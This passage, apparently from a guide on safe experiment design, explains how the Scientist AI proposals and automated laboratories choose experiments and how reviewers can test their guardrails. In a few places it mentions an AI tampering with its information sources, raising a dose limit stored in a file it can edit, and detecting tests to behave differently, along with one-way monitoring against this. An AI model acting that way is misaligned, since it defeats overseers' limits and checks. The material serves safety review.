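Sui and colleagues assume that a run doesn't change the state of the system. They contrast this with earlier work in which the system must be able to return from every state it visits. That problem is harder, and sometimes no safe plan exists.

Checking only the next moment isn't enough, because a car approaching a wall can be safe now and a second later but already be moving too fast to stop. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* therefore requires every plan to end in a state from which safe control is still possible. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) also applies its pessimistic limits to the whole predicted sequence of inputs. It encourages data collection only where the uncertainty exceeds a tolerance set by the user, so the incentive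 to explore disappears once the model is accurate enough.

A recovery plan doesn't help when the harm is permanent, as with a death or the release of a self-spreading organism. If there is no warning sign to measure, the only direct evidence of safety is a series of runs without harm. To be 95% confident that the risk per run is below 1%, an experimenter needs 299 independent runs at the same setting, all without harm. If the risk were 1%, those runs would have a 95% chance of causing the harm at least once. When even one occurrence would be unacceptable, the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a simulation, a contained model or a related system in which the harm is reversible.

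## Judging an AI system that proposes experiments

An AI system that proposes experiments needs a model of the world, a way to score how informative each experiment would be, a set of permitted designs and some check for harm. The fullest published proposal for such a system is the *Scientist AI*, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2025. They want an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. They think science doesn't require an AI agent, because a program can suggest informative experiments and leave people to run them.

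### How the Scientist AI would choose an experiment

The Scientist AI would keep a posterior over competing theories, as the dial's experimenter does over θ. Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues propose training one neural network to estimate the information gain of any experiment and another to generate experiments. The estimator learns from simulated examples. To make each one, the program takes a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator, draws a relevant theory from the posterior and simulates a result. It then computes the same logarithm that is averaged to estimate the gain by simulation, with theories in place of values of θ.

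A single such logarithm is a poor estimate of the gain. With the dial at strength 3, the logarithm is 2.09 bits if the program draws θ = 0.8 and a reading of 2.9, but 0.78 bits if it draws θ = 0.1 and a reading of 1.5. The average over many draws is 1.66 bits. A network trained on enough examples learns to predict this average, and can then score a new experiment without further simulation.

The generator learns from these scores through GFlowNets, a method that trains a network to produce higher-scoring candidates more often. People run or simulate the proposed experiments, and the results update the posterior.

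The score has no term for harm, so Bengio and colleagues also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail against dangerous or unethical experiments. It considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that a proposal violates at least one of them, and rejects the proposal if that probability is above a threshold. Suppose the rule is "do not harm the volunteers", and one plausible interpretation counts a day of nausea as harm. The guardrail would then reject an experiment that will probably cause a day of nausea, even if the rule's author more likely meant something narrower.

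Differences in risk below a threshold don't affect which experiment the generator chooses. With a threshold of 1%, the generator is slightly more likely to choose an experiment with a 0.9% chance of harm and a gain of 3.1 bits than one with a 0.001% chance of harm and a gain of 3.0 bits.

### Tampering and overrated experiments

Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI designing real experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. For example, in a study of how people respond to a news story, it could get clearer data by controlling everything else they read that day. They propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and having the AI treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about. The second measure removes a reason for the AI to plan changes to its own code. But someone still has to define tampering well enough for a program to recognise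 it, and the news example shows how closely tampering can resemble ordinary experimental control.

Even without tampering, a selector can favour overrated experiments. Suppose 1,000 experiments would each yield 1 bit, and the estimator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest estimate will be about 2.6 bits. If a sampler instead chooses experiments in proportion to their estimates, the estimates for its choices will average about 1.25 bits, much closer to the true value. Training the estimator on experiments drawn from the generator should reduce such errors, because these are the kinds of experiments it will score.

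### Sampling and extreme designs

Bengio and colleagues require only that the probability of choosing an experiment rise with its information gain. The simplest version makes the two proportional. On a dial that runs from 0 to 10, a maximiser chooses 10 every time. A proportional sampler still favours strong interventions, with 69% of its choices in the upper half of the range and about 16% in the top tenth. Its choices yield 2.5 bits on average, about a quarter less than the maximiser's 3.33.

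When an experiment has many settings, even a sampler that is not weighted toward strong interventions will usually make at least one setting extreme. Suppose a setting counts as extreme when it lies in the 5% of its range nearest either end. If an experiment has 20 settings and the sampler picks each one uniformly at random, the chance that at least one is extreme is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The chance is higher for a sampler weighted toward informative experiments if information gain rises toward the ends of the ranges.

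How well random sampling protects against harm depends on how many settings must be extreme to cause it. If one extreme setting is enough to burst a vessel, sampling offers little protection. If the vessel bursts only when all 20 settings are extreme, sampling protects it almost completely, because a uniformly random design has only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of making them all extreme. A maximiser with a linear model would choose a corner, where all 20 are extreme.

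### When the guardrail misses a dangerous experiment

Sampling has a larger advantage when the guardrail makes mistakes. Suppose the 200 most informative of 1,000 candidates are harmful. The guardrail approves every safe candidate and wrongly approves each harmful one with 1% probability, independently of the others.

A maximiser runs the most informative candidate that the guardrail approves, so it picks a harmful one whenever the guardrail misses at least one of the 200 harmful candidates. Even though the guardrail catches 99% of harmful candidates, this happens with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

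Now suppose a sampler gives each harmful candidate twice the weight of a safe one, and draws again whenever the guardrail rejects a candidate. On average, the guardrail passes two harmful candidates, with a combined weight of 4, and 800 safe ones, with a combined weight of 800. The chance of picking a harmful one is about 4/804, or 0.5%.

This advantage depends on the harmful candidates having only twice the weight. An engineer who finds that the sampler wastes time on mediocre experiments can raise every weight to a power greater than one, which makes the sampler behave more like a maximiser.

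| Power | Weight of a harmful candidate relative to a safe one | Chance of picking a harmful candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 4% |
| 8 | 256 | 34% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 61% |
| Maximiser | No limit | 87% |

A reviewer should therefore ask how sharp the sampler is, and review it again if someone changes the power. The number of candidates matters too. With 10,000 candidates, of which 2,000 are harmful, the maximiser is almost certain to pick a harmful one, while the original sampler's risk stays at 0.5% per round. Over 100 rounds with new candidates each time, however, the original sampler has a 39% chance of picking at least one harmful experiment.

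The people who run the experiments are a further safeguard. Suppose they catch 90% of the harmful proposals that the guardrail misses, and the selector offers its next choice after each refusal. Each harmful candidate then has a 0.1% chance of passing both checks. The maximiser's risk falls from 87% to 18%, and the sampler's to 0.05%. These figures assume that the people judge each proposal for themselves, because they would catch none of the harmful proposals the guardrail missed if they accepted its estimate.

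The guardrail's mistakes may not be independent either. Suppose all 200 harmful candidates produce the same toxic gas, and there is a 1% chance that the guardrail's model omits that gas. The maximiser's risk on the first experiment is then only 1%, and the sampler's is a third of that. But if the model does omit the gas, the maximiser picks a harmful experiment every time until someone notices, and the sampler does so one time in three.

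### How the proposal has changed

Bengio has since continued the work at LawZero, which is building the Scientist AI. Its newer publications put less emphasis on generating experiments. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that scientifically informative experiments can be harmful, but say their system neither runs experiments nor seeks new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages their predictions. For example, if one theory gives an event a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the system answers 50% and leaves open which theory is right.

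This differs markedly from the 2025 plan, which included a generator that would look for experiments to distinguish between such theories. The generator in the 2026 overview instead produces hypotheses and explanations, which a neutral probability estimator then checks. A laboratory that wants to settle the question would have to add its own experiment selector, which would bring back the preference for informative experiments.

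In the newer design, anything that pursues a goal belongs in the *scaffold*, which is ordinary, inspectable software outside the predictive model. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how the parts would fit together. People define the goals, the boundaries, the unacceptable harms and the risk thresholds, and decide which actions need human approval. The scaffold proposes an action, and the model, called the Predictor, estimates its consequences. Separate software that controls the tools and permissions can then allow the action, request a revised plan, refer the action to a person or switch to a safer alternative. Other checks confirm details such as authorisation and the target's identity, so the Predictor isn't the only safeguard.

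Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal rule for the guardrail. It compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it stays silent. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by α or more:

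log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% probability. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to one of the harms on the designers' list, so the system gives no answer. The same concern applies to an experiment that is safe to run but whose results would help someone make a weapon. A reviewer should consider what people could do with the data as well as the side effects of collecting it.

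To apply the formal rule to experiments, a laboratory could compare running an experiment with not running it. The rule would then measure relative changes in risk, so it can block an experiment that adds little risk and allow one that adds much more. Suppose α is 0.1. An experiment that raises the chance of harm from 0.001% to 0.01% increases the log-odds by 2.3, so the guardrail blocks it. An experiment that raises the chance from 30% to 31% increases the log-odds by only 0.05, so the guardrail allows it, even though it adds more than a hundred times as much probability of harm. The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which is false if stopping a patient's treatment is dangerous.

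Bengio and colleagues point out that many acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose 100 experiments each add 0.05 to the log-odds of the same harm. Together they add 5, which multiplies the odds by 148 and raises a 0.1% chance of harm to 13%, although every experiment passed the check. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the releases, much as an experimenter can divide an acceptable risk among runs.

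The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a specified harm too much. The bound is small if dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't make them much more common. The argument that they are rare relies on harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, suppose a Predictor screens a chatbot's messages, and 100 users come to severe harm only if it misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

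A dangerous experiment may result from a single error, which has a 1% chance of occurring in the same illustration. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and they leave the safety of scaffolds that act as agents to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't reduce the 87% risk in the maximiser example.

The paper also acknowledges that a Predictor with limited training can be overconfident on rare questions. It compares this to an established scientific theory that fails when an experiment explores conditions nobody has tested. An information-seeking selector often proposes such experiments, so errors that are rare across ordinary questions could be common among its choices. A laboratory should measure the guardrail's error rate on the experiments its own selector proposes.

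### Automated laboratories in 2026

Some laboratories already let a program choose and run physical experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces these systems back to two robots, Adam and Eve. Adam studied the functions of yeast genes. It chose and ran experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, then revised the probability of each. Eve searched for drug candidates, using the results of each round of tests to choose the next.

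King defines a *self-driving laboratory* as one that chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments "within a defined experimental domain". People define that domain by choosing the materials, equipment and permitted settings. Some of the limits are physical, since a robot can't use a chemical that nobody has loaded or heat a sample above its heater's maximum temperature. A reviewer can list these limits and work out the most extreme combination they allow.

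Systems built on large language models can have much wider limits. Coscientist, described in 2023, combined such models with internet search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and carry out chemistry tasks. An agent that writes its own procedures can choose the steps as well as the settings. If it builds 10-step procedures from 20 permitted steps, it has about ten trillion to choose from. A reviewer who has approved each step separately has checked almost none of the ways the steps can be combined.

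Some other systems, such as The AI Scientist, experiment only on computers. The AI Scientist automates machine learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. *Nature* published a description of it in March 2026, and according to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), one of its papers had passed peer review for a workshop at a 2025 conference. Its experiments can't cause a chemical spill, but they can waste computing time or run faulty code.

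ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes a system called Albert that divides the work among several AI agents. An Explorer uses laboratory tools to collect initial observations. A Theorist proposes hypotheses with different levels of risk, along with experiments to test them, and a Director chooses the most useful hypothesis to test next. A reviewer should judge the risk that a hypothesis is wrong separately from the danger of testing it, because the test can be harmless or dangerous whether or not the hypothesis is likely to be true. In June, ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) described the combination of AI scientists and autonomous laboratories as still at an early stage.

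Researchers also describe more autonomous systems in terms of information gain. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, distinguish assistants that carry out a task for a human scientist from partners that run the whole cycle of discovery. They write the partner's objective as the expected value of

I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …

where Iₜ is the information gained at step t, and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later discoveries count. This objective, which they offer as one example of scientific utility, has no term for harm. Wei and colleagues leave that to the human scientist, who supplies goals that include safety and ethical limits and steps in when the results drift. The partner plans ahead, so like the planner with the breakable machine, it has a reason to protect equipment only while it still needs it.

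King warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions, and calls for safety measures, complete records and clear accountability. The records should include who set each limit and who can change it. A mechanical stop or a controller setting that the AI has no permission to change limits the dose, whereas the AI could raise a maximum stored in a file it can edit.

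### Tests to run before the first experiment

A single proposal doesn't show why a selector chose it. The selector might have kept a valve closed because opening it would cause harm, or because "closed" came first in a list. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) addresses a similar problem for AI scientists that answer questions about data, such as which type of cell expresses a gene most strongly. It proposes testing the system on pairs of datasets, each made up of an original and an edited copy. A system that follows the evidence should keep its answer if the edit leaves the right answer unchanged, decline to answer if the edit removes the evidence for any answer, and change its answer if the edit makes a different one correct.

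A reviewer can adapt these edits to a selector without running any real experiments. Changing the order of the candidates shouldn't change which experiment the selector chooses. If the reviewer makes all the simulated readings pure noise, every information gain is zero, so the selector should propose nothing, but a program that must always return an experiment will still return one. If the reviewer instead makes the readings much noisier at high strengths, the selector should switch to a lower strength.

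#### Move a limit

The reviewer can lower the maximum of one setting in the simulation and see whether the system's choice drops too. In the dial example, lowering the maximum from 10 to 8 moves a maximiser's choice from 10 to 8 and reduces the information gain from 3.33 to 3.01 bits, so whoever set the limit in effect chose the strength of the experiment. In the detonator example, where the threshold is between 0 and 22, the best test stays at 11 whether the machine's maximum is 25 or 30.

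A sampler's choices vary, so the reviewer has to compare averages. For the proportional sampler, lowering the maximum from 10 to 8 reduces the average strength from 6.3 to 5.1, a difference that 1,000 draws will show clearly. If any choice exceeds the new limit, the system isn't enforcing it. Together with a selection profile, this test shows which settings the selector tends to push to their limits.

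#### Ask what a gentler design would cost

The reviewer should also ask for the gentlest designs that keep 90%, 75% and 50% of the maximum gain. For the dial, these are:

| Share of the maximum gain | Strength | Runs needed for the precision of one run at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 11 |

If a system reports only bits, gentle designs can seem to need fewer runs than they do, because a design that keeps half the bits may still need 11 times as many runs. For designs with several unknowns, the reviewer can get the number of runs from D-efficiency and then compare the total harm of each plan.

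#### Plant dangerous designs

To test the guardrail, the reviewer can take designs that experts know are harmful, add them to the simulated candidates, and give them the highest information scores. If the guardrail catches all of 299 independent test cases, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%, by the same calculation as for runs without harm. That might be enough for the proportional sampler. But with 200 harmful candidates, a maximiser needs a guardrail that misses only about 1 in 20,000 to keep its risk at 1%, and the reviewer would need about 60,000 test cases without a miss to show that. Replacing the maximiser with a sampler is likely to be easier.

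The planted designs should look like ordinary proposals. Lu and Bengio note that a capable agent might detect a test and behave differently, and they suggest monitoring through a one-way channel that the agent can't see or influence. The reviewer can use such a channel to check whether the system chooses the same way in normal use as it does in the tests.

#### Add a harmful setting that yields no information

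The last test adds an imaginary valve to the simulation. Opening it releases solvent into a river but has no effect on the readings, so a selector that accounts for the harm should keep it closed. The reviewer can then vary the valve to find out what determines whether the selector opens it.

| Imaginary valve | Selector that scores only information | Selector that also accounts for harm |
|---|---|---|
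| Harmful, with no effect on the readings | Depends on how the program breaks ties | Closed |
| Harmful, and slightly improves the readings | Open | Closed, if the harm outweighs the gain |
| Harmless, and slightly improves the readings | Open | Open |

The reviewer should repeat the test, because a selector that breaks ties at random will leave the valve closed half the time. The chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 0.1%. If the selector always takes the first candidate in the list, the reviewer should put the experiment that opens the valve first. The test with the harmless valve shows whether the selector is avoiding the harm or anything unfamiliar.

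The reviewer should also try a release small enough to pass the guardrail. The 2025 Scientist AI design might fail this version of the test, because neither its information score nor its threshold favors closing the valve. A simple remedy is a rule that returns every setting to its usual position unless moving it adds a worthwhile amount of information.
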